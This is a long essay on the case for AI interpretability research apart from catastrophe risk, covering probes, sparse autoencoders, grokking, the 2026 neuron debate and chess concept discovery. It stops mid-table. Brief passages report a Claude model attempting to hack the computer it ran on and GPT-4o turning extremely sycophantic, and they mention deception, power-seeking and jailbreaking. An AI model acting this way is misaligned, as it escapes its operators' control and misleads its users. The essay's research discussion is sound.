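# The case for interpretability research from science, law and commerce alone

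## What interpretability research is and how a case for it is built

Interpretability research is the study of how a trained AI model's internal workings produce its outputs. The models range from small statistical formulas that score loan applicants to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers in one branch, mechanistic interpretability, look for the internal steps that cause a model to behave as it does.

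AI companies and safety researchers often defend interpretability research as protection against catastrophe, because someone who can look inside a powerful system may find a dangerous tendency before it does damage. Other people want the research for different reasons. Biologists hope to learn something from models trained on DNA, engineers want to know why a product fails, a rejected borrower wants to know why, and a court may have to decide who pays for an injury. Advocates tend to offer these reasons alongside the argument from catastrophe, so it is hard to tell how strong they are on their own.

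### Why a trained model is opaque to its makers

An ordinary program does what its programmers wrote. If a character in a video game speaks a line, somebody put the line there. This example comes from *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude. A neural network is trained instead. Its makers choose how to arrange many simple arithmetic units, called neurons, in connected layers. They set the network's numbers at random and run data through it. After each batch of data, an algorithm shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved the output. After enough rounds the network can translate or write code, though nobody wrote a procedure for translating. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large survey of the field, people specify how models learn but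 not what they learn. Amodei compares the process to growing a plant, where the gardener picks the species, the water and the trellis but cannot predict the exact shape.

A model is opaque even to the company that trained it, which can read every number in it. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023) says that its researchers understand the mathematics of a trained network exactly, because each neuron performs simple arithmetic, but don't understand why that arithmetic produces the behaviour they see. Neuroscientists have a similar problem with brains, but much worse access. In an artificial network, a researcher can record every neuron, change any of them, and run the same input again.

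### The parts of a model and the tools for studying them

A model's internals consist of its weights and its activations. Weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same from one input to the next. Activations are the numbers the model computes on a given input. For example, a neuron with weights 3 and −1 that receives the inputs 2 and 4 computes 3×2 − 1×4 = 2, which is its activation. A black-box tester examines only the model's inputs and outputs, for example by giving it a thousand arithmetic problems and marking the answers.

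Early researchers hoped that each neuron would stand for one concept. Some neurons in image models did. Amodei describes one that detected cars, partly by checking whether wheel-detecting neurons were active for the area below. But in language models, most neurons responded to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a 2026 guide for lay readers, explains why with a toy example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Each concept is represented by a pair of neurons, and a thousand neurons make 499,500 pairs. Researchers call this packing of many concepts into fewer neurons superposition. A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to something a person can name. Anthropic found one in a language model that corresponds to genres of music that express discontent.

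A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to detect one property from a model's activations. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a hypothetical model with three neurons whose activations average (0.8, 0, 0.35) on texts about cats. These three numbers define a "cat direction". To score a new set of activations, the researcher multiplies each one by the corresponding number in the cat direction and adds the results. Activations of (0.7, 0.1, 0.3) score about 0.67, which suggests the text is about cats, while (0, 0.9, 0.1) scores only about 0.04. In practice, a researcher usually fits the direction to labelled examples, and the quality of those examples limits how accurate the probe can be.

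A probe requires the researcher to know in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features drawn from a large learned set. It turns the list of activations *a* into a much longer list *f*, nearly all zeros, and then tries to rebuild the original from *f*. In a common version, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

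‖a − â‖² + λ‖f‖₁

Here â is the rebuilt list, ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the entries in *f*, and λ sets the penalty for using many features at once. Training therefore pushes the network to rebuild the list accurately from few features, and researchers hope this makes each entry of *f* represent one concept. Anthropic used this method to extract over 30 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more.

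Researchers disagree about how good these features are. According to Astral Codex Ten, by 2024 and 2025 different teams were getting different maps of the same model, and a feature that looked like "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text. Barez and colleagues warn that many extracted features may play no causal role. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) also cast doubt on the premise that neurons themselves are a hopeless place to start. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they found that neurons in one main type of layer give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders.

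Once researchers have found a feature, they can use it to steer the model, which means changing the model's behaviour by adding to or removing from its activations while it runs. Steering replaces the activations *a* with *a* + α*d*, where *d* is the feature's direction and α is the strength. Anthropic did this with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the resulting "Golden Gate Claude" brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Features that work together form a circuit, a set of connected features or neurons that carry out an identifiable step of computation. For the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", Anthropic's researchers traced a path in which the "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin".

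Attribution methods score how much each input contributed to an output. A lender might use one to learn that an applicant's debt counted most against her. LIME and SHAP are two of the best known. LIME fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour near a single case, and requires only the ability to query the model, not access to its internals. SHAP divides the output into shares, one for each input. For images, a saliency map marks the pixels to which the output is most sensitive. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) points out that a saliency map is valid only locally, and that moving one pixel can produce a very different map.

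Developers can also avoid the problem by building an inherently interpretable model, one simple enough that a person can follow its reasoning. The credit-scoring company FICO uses logistic regression, which adds up points for things like late payments and the age of accounts and converts the total into a probability. Anyone with the list of points can redo the sum. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that such models supply their own explanations, and that explanations added afterwards to an opaque model are often unreliable. Lipton is less sure that simple kinds of model are easy to understand. No one can follow a formula with thousands of terms, and even a short one can mislead. For example, the apparent link between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the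 formula also includes old age.

### Three things that "explaining a model" can mean

Lipton retells a case described by Rich Caruana and colleagues, in which a model trained to predict which pneumonia patients would die rated people with asthma as lower risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively and so more of them survived.

Describing this model's mechanism means showing how it calculates a score from a patient's record, and where in that calculation asthma lowers the score. Explaining a single decision means telling a doctor which facts about the patient put her in the low-risk group, and perhaps what would have had to be different for the model to place her in another group (a counterfactual explanation). Predicting the model's behaviour means knowing what it will do with patients it has not seen. For example, if a hospital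 used it to decide whom to treat first, it would put asthmatics at the back of the queue.

Each of these is possible without the others. A tester who never looks at the mechanism can still predict the asthma problem by entering the same record twice, once with asthma and once without. Conversely, Barez and colleagues note that most current methods for finding circuits explain how a model chose a single word or part of a word. That is far from enough to predict a conversation. Reasons are the easiest of the three to fake. Lipton describes a game-playing system in which one model chose the moves and a second learned to produce commentary like that of human players. The commentary could sound right without having any connection to why the first model chose its moves. A faithful explanation, by contrast, matches what caused the output.

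*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) ties the kind of explanation needed to the user's purpose. A scientist or someone looking for bias usually wants a global explanation, which describes patterns that hold across all cases, while a rejected loan applicant wants a local one, which explains a single decision. The paper also proposes a test in which a person sees an explanation and a new input, then predicts what the model will output, whether or not that output is correct. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) likewise connects understanding a system with being able to predict it and put the knowledge to use.

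*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field still has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Barez and colleagues use two working criteria, that the analysis engages with a model's internals and that it supports causal claims by intervening. For example, a probe that detects a patient's sex in a model's activations shows only that the information is there. If a researcher then removes that information and the diagnosis changes, the model was using it.

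### Where the motives come from

Lipton wrote his paper because researchers kept claiming their models were interpretable without saying what the word meant or why anyone should want an interpretable model. He found five motives in the literature: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decisions. He argued that if trust just means confidence that a model performs well, an accurate model is already trustworthy and interpretability adds nothing. Trust requires more than accuracy only when accuracy leaves out something people care about. For example, a crime forecast may predict arrests correctly partly because police already patrol certain neighbourhoods more heavily.

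The other four are more definite. Causality, for Lipton, is the hope that a model's associations will suggest hypotheses that scientists can test by experiment. Transferability concerns conditions that differ from the training data. In the pneumonia case, using the model would change the treatment that made its predictions true. Informativeness is about helping a person decide. A doctoral student who asks where to send a paper, for example, gets little from just the name of a conference. On fairness, accuracy measures give little assurance that a tool for predicting reoffending does not discriminate by race.

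Behind all five Lipton sees one cause, a mismatch between the score that training optimises and the costs that matter in use. An employer wants hiring decisions that are productive, ethical and legal, and can only write the first of these down as a number. Doshi-Velez and Kim call the same gap incompleteness, and they are careful to separate it from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can put a figure on the error and reason with it. Incompleteness means that nobody has managed to state the goal in full. They give five places where it occurs:

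- scientific understanding, since no one can fully specify in advance what would count as knowledge;
- safety, since no one can list every situation in which a complex system might fail;
- ethics, since people may not foresee a bias until it turns up in the data;
- mismatched objectives, such as a clinical system that optimises cholesterol and ignores whether patients will take the pills;
- trade-offs, for instance between privacy and accuracy, where people may have to decide case by case.

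They also say nobody needs an explanation when mistakes have no serious consequences, or when people have studied the problem so thoroughly in practice that they trust the system without one. Their examples include machines that sort mail by postal code and systems that keep aircraft from colliding. The aircraft example shows that high stakes alone do not make an explanation necessary.

"Safety" in this list means an ordinary engineering problem, such as a car that leaves the road in conditions nobody tested. Neither paper's argument relies on AI causing a catastrophe. By the time of *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of ways to explain language models, the motives had become fairly standard: ethics, safety, accountability, scientific understanding and debugging. The survey calls accountability "perhaps the core motivation".

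Amodei's essay reverses the emphasis. It begins with the dangers of systems that deceive people or seek power, and of users who trick a model into helping with weapons. He then lists other problems that opacity causes. Companies keep AI out of high-stakes finance and safety-critical work because they cannot bound its errors, and lenders cannot use opaque models for mortgages where the law requires an explanation. Models predict DNA and protein sequences well without giving biologists much insight into them. Opacity also makes it harder to judge whether an AI system is, or could become, sentient. These problems take up a couple of paragraphs in a long essay, whose urgency comes instead from what Amodei calls a race between interpretability and the growing intelligence of models. The survey by Barez and colleagues is also about safety, but it adds curiosity as a motive in its own right, as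 well as the chance that a model trained on chess or Go has found something its developers never knew.

### Four questions for any argument

Adding motives to a list is easy, but anyone who uses one to argue for funding research has to answer four questions.

1. Is there a need?
2. Does meeting it require internals?
3. Do the methods deliver?
4. Do they beat the alternatives for their cost?

An argument has to pass all four. The mail-sorting machine already fails on need. On internals, Barez and colleagues list cases where testing a model's behaviour is not enough. Tests can show that a model has an ability but cannot show that it lacks one. Two models can also give the same results on every test even though one relies on a shortcut that will fail on unfamiliar inputs. Someone who needs a guarantee beyond the tested cases therefore has a reason to look inside the model.

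Looking inside a model may not provide that guarantee. Amodei concedes that there is a gap between finding features and getting practical value from them. Researchers can also know what a feature represents without knowing what suppressing it will do. Astral Codex Ten describes an example from Anthropic's work on its Claude Mythos Preview model, which sometimes tried to hack the computer it was running on. When researchers suppressed features for security risks and unsafe code, the model became more aggressive, apparently because those features had been helping to restrain it.

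Comparison with alternatives is the step that enthusiasts most often skip. Mechanistic work takes computing power and a great deal of researchers' time, and it slows development. According to Astral Codex Ten, sparse autoencoders generally did no better than simpler methods in practical uses such as lie detection. Some of those simpler methods, such as probes, also read a model's internals, so this result doesn't necessarily count against interpretability as a whole. The alternative may also be a different model. If a scorecard predicts loan defaults about as well as a neural network, Rudin advises using the scorecard. But a scorecard can't summarise a contract, so this alternative isn't available for work of that kind.

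### Krishnan's objection

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan makes the strongest objection to inferring from a practical need that we must understand a model's internals. She grants that people who complain about black boxes have real aims, but says interpretability is usually a means to a further end, such as justification or non-discrimination, which people can often reach in other ways. She argues that describing the problem as a lack of interpretability mistakes one possible solution for the problem and stops people looking for others. She would start with the ends instead. For example, a bank that wants to know whether its model treats men and women differently can run matched applications through it and compare the answers.

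Krishnan also doubts that describing a model's mechanism would give people what they ask for. She compares it to a person who, asked to defend an answer, describes how their neurons are firing (quoted in Pedeferri's 2021 summary of the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute). That description could be true in every detail without justifying the answer, which is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to satisfy a rejected applicant with a circuit diagram.

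Doshi-Velez and Kim unintentionally help her case by observing that once researchers had formal definitions of fairness and privacy, rigorous work on both flourished without any need for interpretability. But their idea of incompleteness also shows the limits of the objection. Matched applications test for a bias that someone has already thought of. They are much less useful against a bias that nobody has named, and Doshi-Velez and Kim argue for explanation in exactly those cases. The strength of the objection therefore depends largely on whether people can state their aim precisely enough to test for it. The objection applies even less to scientific curiosity about models, because there the researcher wants to know the mechanism itself.

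Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept. In *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023), the philosopher Thomas Grote takes up the dispute for medicine. He argues that opacity is a problem in so far as it threatens two goals, that models still work on new patients and that clinicians and machines make good decisions together. He weighs explanations added afterwards, reliance on a proven track record, and models that are interpretable by design, and prefers the last. Like Krishnan, Grote starts from the ends to be served, but he returns to a form of interpretability.

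### If catastrophe were impossible

A non-catastrophe motive for interpretability research is a reason that would still hold if everyone knew that no AI system could ever cause a catastrophe, meaning mass death or a permanent loss of human control. Everything else in that world would be the same as in ours, so models would still misread scans, turn down borrowers for bad reasons, invent legal citations and delete customers' files.

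If preventing catastrophe were not a reason for interpretability research, some of it would still continue, if only because people are curious. The question is how much of the present research would still be worth doing, and which parts. A one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing a disaster that kills millions would justify almost any laboratory, whereas a tool for finding software faults has to be worth more than the extra testers the same money would hire. The race Amodei describes would lose much of its urgency, but his remarks about lending and biology would be no weaker. The choice of methods could also change, because a lender wants a reason for each decision and a biologist wants a pattern in a protein, and neither has much use for a detector of hidden intentions.

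## Understanding neural networks as a scientific aim

Curiosity depends less on danger than any other motive for this research. A person who wants to know how a language model works, much as a biologist wants to know how a cell divides, would want it just as much if every model were harmless. As a case for doing the research, the wish rests on three premises:

1. Neural networks are an important kind of object that people understand poorly.
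2. Knowledge of such objects is worth having.
3. Interpretability research produces that knowledge.

Few people dispute that large neural networks are poorly understood. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* calls this an anomaly, because technology and its underlying science usually advance together, and in AI only the technology has. Goodfire is a start-up that sells interpretability tools, so it gains if people believe this, but the harshest critics of interpretability research also agree that large models are opaque.

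The second premise needs some care because a company may retire a language model a year or two after releasing it, and a full account of one retired model would have little value by itself. The valuable knowledge also applies to other networks, such as which structures training tends to produce and why. Chris Olah, who led much of the early work on circuits, has long held that machine learning should seek understanding first, as the natural sciences do. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) made general claims about neural networks that were specific enough for others to test.

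Most of the dispute is about the third premise, and it depends on what counts as understanding.

### Understanding, prediction and description

A scientist understands a neural network when she knows how its parts produce its behaviour, can work out what would happen if a part or an input changed, and holds this knowledge in a form short enough to reason with. Prediction alone is not enough, because a harbour master with a good tide table can predict high water without knowing that the Moon affects the tides. A complete description is not enough either, since a printout of every weight provides one and nobody learns how a network works by reading it.

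Mario Krenn, a researcher in Tübingen who works on AI for physics, expects computers to produce solutions fairly soon that physicists can't understand. He finds this unacceptable because the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026). A network that gave only correct answers would satisfy an engineer, but it wouldn't give Krenn the understanding he wants.

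The philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a program in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020). Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm the whole system follows. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on one occasion, with particular data on a particular machine. Researchers can record every activation in a neural network, so they have nearly perfect run transparency, but they usually lack functional transparency.

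To work out the algorithm from the record of a run, researchers have to divide the network into parts, but the boundaries between parts aren't labelled. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) treats this as an open problem and draws on the philosophy of science to suggest that different explanatory aims may call for different divisions of the same network. Doctors and chemists also divide the body differently, and both divisions are valid.

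### A network that learned to add

The clearest success so far concerns a very small network. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the kind of network behind language models, to add two numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. They showed it 30% of the possible pairs. It soon memorised those but got most of the others wrong. Thousands of training steps later, it began to answer almost every pair correctly, including pairs it had never seen. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking", and the team wanted to know what had changed inside the network.

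They found that the network had learned to add by rotating. It picks a few whole numbers *k*, called frequencies, and for each one turns the input *a* into an angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113. It stores the sine and cosine of that angle, does the same for *b*, and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* · cos *wb* − sin *wa* · sin *wb*

sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = sin *wa* · cos *wb* + cos *wa* · sin *wb*

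The network now has the angle for the sum without having computed the sum. It then gives every possible answer *c* a score, approximately

score(*c*) = Σ αₖ cos *wₖ*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

where the sum runs over the chosen frequencies and αₖ is the weight on each. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so every term peaks at the right answer. The network that the team studied most closely used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

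A clock with seven hours is small enough to check by hand. Take *a* = 5 and *b* = 4, so that the right answer is 9 − 7 = 2, and use frequencies 1 and 2 with equal weights. For frequency 1, the cosines of the two angles are −0.22 and −0.90, and the sines are −0.97 and −0.43. The first identity gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22, which is the cosine of the angle for 9 and also for 2. The scores come out as follows:

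| Candidate *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores 0.38 higher than the next-best answer. With both frequencies, the margin grows to 1.60, because the wrong answers that score nearly as high as the right one are different at each frequency. On the full clock, a single frequency would leave a margin of only about 0.0015, which explains why the network needs several.

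Several independent checks supported this account. The weights that turn numbers into activations contained only a handful of frequencies. A single frequency accounted for most of the variation in over four fifths of the network's 512 neurons. The formula above reproduced about 95% of the variation in the scores. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network worse, while deleting all frequencies except those five did it no harm.

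Knowing the mechanism also let the researchers explain the delayed jump in accuracy. They measured how much of the rotation algorithm was present at each stage of training and found that it grew steadily while the network still failed on unseen pairs. The jump came later, as training removed the memorised answers. Someone who watched only the test scores would have concluded that the ability appeared all at once. The result meets a demanding standard of understanding, and it is of scientific interest even to people who have no worries about AI.

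The result is also about a toy problem, addition, which has a short mathematical description that the researchers knew how to recognise. The finding carries over only imperfectly to other networks. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues found that small changes in a network's design or starting point could lead it to learn a different algorithm for the same task, and that some networks ran more than one in parallel.

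### When several mechanisms fit one network

Science can accommodate two networks that work by different mechanisms, just as it accommodates two ways of flying. It would be more of a problem if several mechanisms could each explain the same network. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues tested for this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. The networks computed simple logical functions such as exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

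The team used the two usual methods of explaining a network's behaviour. In the first, a researcher finds a small part of the network that reproduces the behaviour, then works out what it computes. In the second, she starts with a candidate algorithm, looks for activations that correspond to each step, and intervenes on them to check the match. Neither method gave a unique explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, a single circuit could have several interpretations, and different algorithms passed the causal tests on the same network.

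For example, a person can compute exclusive-or as "at least one, and not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both give the right answer in all four cases, and with a loose enough rule for matching steps to activations, a researcher can find either procedure in the same set of neurons.

How much this result matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it supports prediction and control. An engineer can accept that view, since she can use any account that tells her which part to change, but someone who wants to know how the network really works can't, at least while the rival accounts contradict each other. The result therefore weakens the scientific motive most.

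It doesn't show that unique explanations are impossible in larger networks. The functions were so simple that an explanation had little behaviour to account for, and a stricter test would rule out some of the rival explanations. The modular addition study was persuasive because the weights, the activations and the deletion experiments all supported the same algorithm. In practice, a circuit that reproduces a behaviour is a hypothesis about the mechanism, and researchers have done little to test many published circuits beyond checking that they reproduce the behaviour.

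### Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection, and Potts's replies

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue that the search for mechanisms is a mistake. They say a large model is a complex system, like the weather or a brain, and nobody should expect its behaviour to reduce to a few parts with clear roles. There may be no way to compress a model's weights, which can fill a terabyte, into a few pages of explanation that a person can hold in mind without losing most of what matters.

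Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to past disappointments. Saliency maps looked informative but often weren't. A long study of how DeepMind's Chinchilla model answers multiple-choice questions produced only a partial account of one narrow skill, and sparse autoencoders disappointed the same company's researchers. They would instead work from the top down, as meteorologists do when they study fronts and pressure systems without tracking molecules. In a model, that means finding patterns spread over many activations that correspond to something like honesty, and learning to read and steer them. This approach still requires studying a model's internals, so they object only to one way of explaining networks.

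Christopher Potts, a linguist and computer scientist at Stanford, answered a range of sceptics three months later without naming these two. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) addresses the claim that explanations of ever more complex systems must become too complex to use. He replies that biologists aren't giving up on understanding living things, and that neural networks should be much easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built.

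That reply shows that networks are convenient to experiment on, but not that what they have learned can be compressed. The modular addition network could be compressed from more than 200,000 weights to one formula because addition is simple. A list of capital cities has no formula, and a language model stores many facts of that kind. But the comparison with biology suggests a better answer than Potts's. Geneticists understand how DNA codes for proteins without being able to recite a genome, and researchers could likewise learn how models store and retrieve facts without cataloguing every fact. The compression argument is strong against a complete explanation of a large model but much weaker against general knowledge of how such models work, which is also the knowledge that is valuable under the second premise.

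Potts compares people who think engineering needs results more than theories to structural engineers who see no use for models of wind shear. He lists cases in which analysis led to better AI models. For example, the discovery of induction heads, parts of a transformer that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text, influenced the design of later kinds of network. He also counts informal analysis of how networks behave as interpretability work. This broad definition makes his claim that the field has helped hard to deny, but it also makes the claim weak evidence that studying circuits has helped.

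Potts concedes more on safety, where he says he still has no success story for interpretability. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and developers fixed it by changing its post-training and system prompt. As far as the public knows, they did not use circuit analysis. This should worry anyone who defends interpretability only as a safety measure. Potts's advice to the field includes developing deeper theory, analysing phenomena people care about, and diversifying away from AI safety.

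In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly on the way to safe general AI. The change was notable because Nanda had led the work on modular addition. But the team was deciding what would be most useful for safety, and its decision is no reason for people who simply want to know how networks work to stop studying them.

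Another option is to study models trained to be easier to interpret. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes language models trained this way, in which researchers found small, understandable circuits that were sufficient for simple behaviours. OpenAI calls this a very ambitious bet with a long path ahead. Studying these models may teach researchers a lot about ordinary ones, provided they can show that both work the same way.

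### The 2026 dispute over neurons

For years most researchers thought that individual neurons were the wrong parts to study because networks pack unrelated concepts into them. In October 2026 Cammarata, one of the people whose findings had established that view, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it rested on a misreading. He revisits two famous examples from the image model InceptionV1. One is a neuron that responded to both cats and the fronts of cars. According to a summary of his argument in Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim That AI Models May Be Easier* (2026), the neuron was detecting a V shape that the two have in common. The other is a circuit he and Olah found in 2019, in which information about cars seemed to be stored in a set of dog neurons for later parts of the network to read back out. He now says that nothing later in the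 network reads it back out, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second circuit with that structure.

Cammarata then retrained the image model with ordinary improvements to its design, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer made sense, but he reports that 99% to 100% of them were easy to interpret in the new version. He thinks much of what remains hard to interpret comes from neurons that develop new uses out of existing ones. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

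Cammarata's estimate for Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, was the number that spread. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as "poles". In a preliminary audit, about 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata acknowledges that the new number is imprecise, since it depends on how weak an activation one considers and on what one counts as a single thing. A "Titanic" neuron, for instance, also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. He would have left the score out, but early reviewers felt lost without one.

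Two kinds of evidence followed in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested a related Qwen model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the essay's technical companion, which Cammarata co-wrote. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied to zero raised the model's loss, its error in predicting text, by 2.9%. They had AI agents write a short description of each neuron, and another model used those descriptions to judge, with 95% accuracy, whether the neuron would fire on a passage. They could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words). This last result is more impressive than the 95%, because the accuracy test only required telling a neuron's passages apart from random text. If a neuron fires on mentions of Colorado, a rough description is enough to do that.

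The second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, looked at both what makes each neuron fire and what it contributes to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model fires on text about two seemingly unrelated topics, a password-cracking program and the Gospels. In both cases it makes the model more likely to say "John", for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This supports the general direction of the essay but doesn't test the 90% figure, because the measure would miss a neuron that contributes unrelated concepts at different times.

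The essay quickly drew objections. Potts said that it was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier, Newsroom America reports. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals, and thought the essay would give the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Nanda called the work interesting but said it did not significantly change the state of the field.

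Potts's remark applies better to the essay than to the later experiments. Hilton's is more serious, but it could be true alongside Cammarata's 90% because the two figures count different things. A student may know nine in ten words of a contract and still not know what it commits her to. There is no agreed unit for measuring how much of a model people understand, and Newsroom America notes that Cammarata himself considers it an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

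*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026), gives some idea of the size of that question. The group measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed on every token to keep the rise in error within the same 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the larger models have so many more neurons. The same happened in every family of ordinary models the group tested. Even if each of those 286,000 neurons had one clear job, a person couldn't read 286,000 short descriptions to find out why a model chose one word, so Hendrycks and Hiscott's worry about compression would still apply. Researchers would need a short account of how the neurons work together, like the one Nanda and colleagues found for addition, and they don't have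 one for a large language model.

Arora and colleagues had published a similar result on neurons in January, so the autumn's claims did not rest on one company's word. One researcher withdrew his own canonical example after re-examining it, and within weeks people outside his company were testing related claims on other openly available models. The third premise holds for small networks and for a growing number of particular facts about large ones, but not yet for a large model as a whole.

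The next tests should be harder. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that a theory is valuable when it predicts what happens in new situations, and proposes asking whether a researcher learns more from an explanation than from reading the prompt. Suitable test material includes gibberish, patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself, and prompts designed to break the model's safeguards. A description that works on ordinary web text might fail on all of these. Separately, inneratom-ai plans a labelling study of the 90% figure.

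## Learning about the world from a trained model

The modular addition study showed researchers how a network adds, but it taught them nothing new about addition. A biologist who examines the inside of a model trained on proteins usually hopes to learn about proteins, and may care little how the model works. She can show that the model relies on some pattern by studying the model alone, but to show that the pattern is true of proteins, she needs evidence from proteins themselves.

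The case for reading internals in order to learn about the world has three premises:

1. Some models have learned regularities that people do not know.
2. Researchers can read those regularities from the models' internals.
3. People can check what they read without relying on the model.

The first premise is most plausible where a model outperforms every human expert. Even then, the model may simply calculate more than people can, or use familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. Chess is a good test case because people have recorded their knowledge of it for centuries and can measure how well someone plays.

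### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) trained probes on its activations and found many concepts that human players use. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) studied a different chess model. It could read human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the model's early layers, but only 50% to 65% in its deeper ones. The deeper layers may contain ideas that people lack, or they may contain the familiar ideas in a form that is harder to read.

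Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for the unfamiliar ideas, which a probe for a known concept would miss. Before it moves, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations, and the team compared the continuation it preferred with ones it rejected. They recorded the activations at each step *t*, calling them *z*⁺ for the preferred line and *z*⁻ for a rejected one, and looked for a direction *v* such that

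*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every step,

while keeping ‖*v*‖₁, the total size of the entries in *v*, as small as possible. The dot stands for the same multiply-and-add that a probe performs. A direction that meets these conditions is a candidate concept, something that the good plan has more of than the bad plan at every step. For plans that work by avoiding something, the team reversed the inequality. They used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, so that any concept they found would be one the program had learned late in training.

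They then tested whether each concept could be taught to another program. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished one in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. To test for novelty, they tried to reconstruct each remaining concept's direction from activations on AlphaZero's own games and from activations on grandmasters' games, and kept the concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction. This removed 27.1% of the remainder, leaving 17 or 18 of every thousand original candidates. A concept could count as novel even if some player had already thought of it, as long as it was poorly represented in the games people have played.

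Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, took part in the human test. Without being told what the concepts were, each solved a set of puzzles covering three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
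| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
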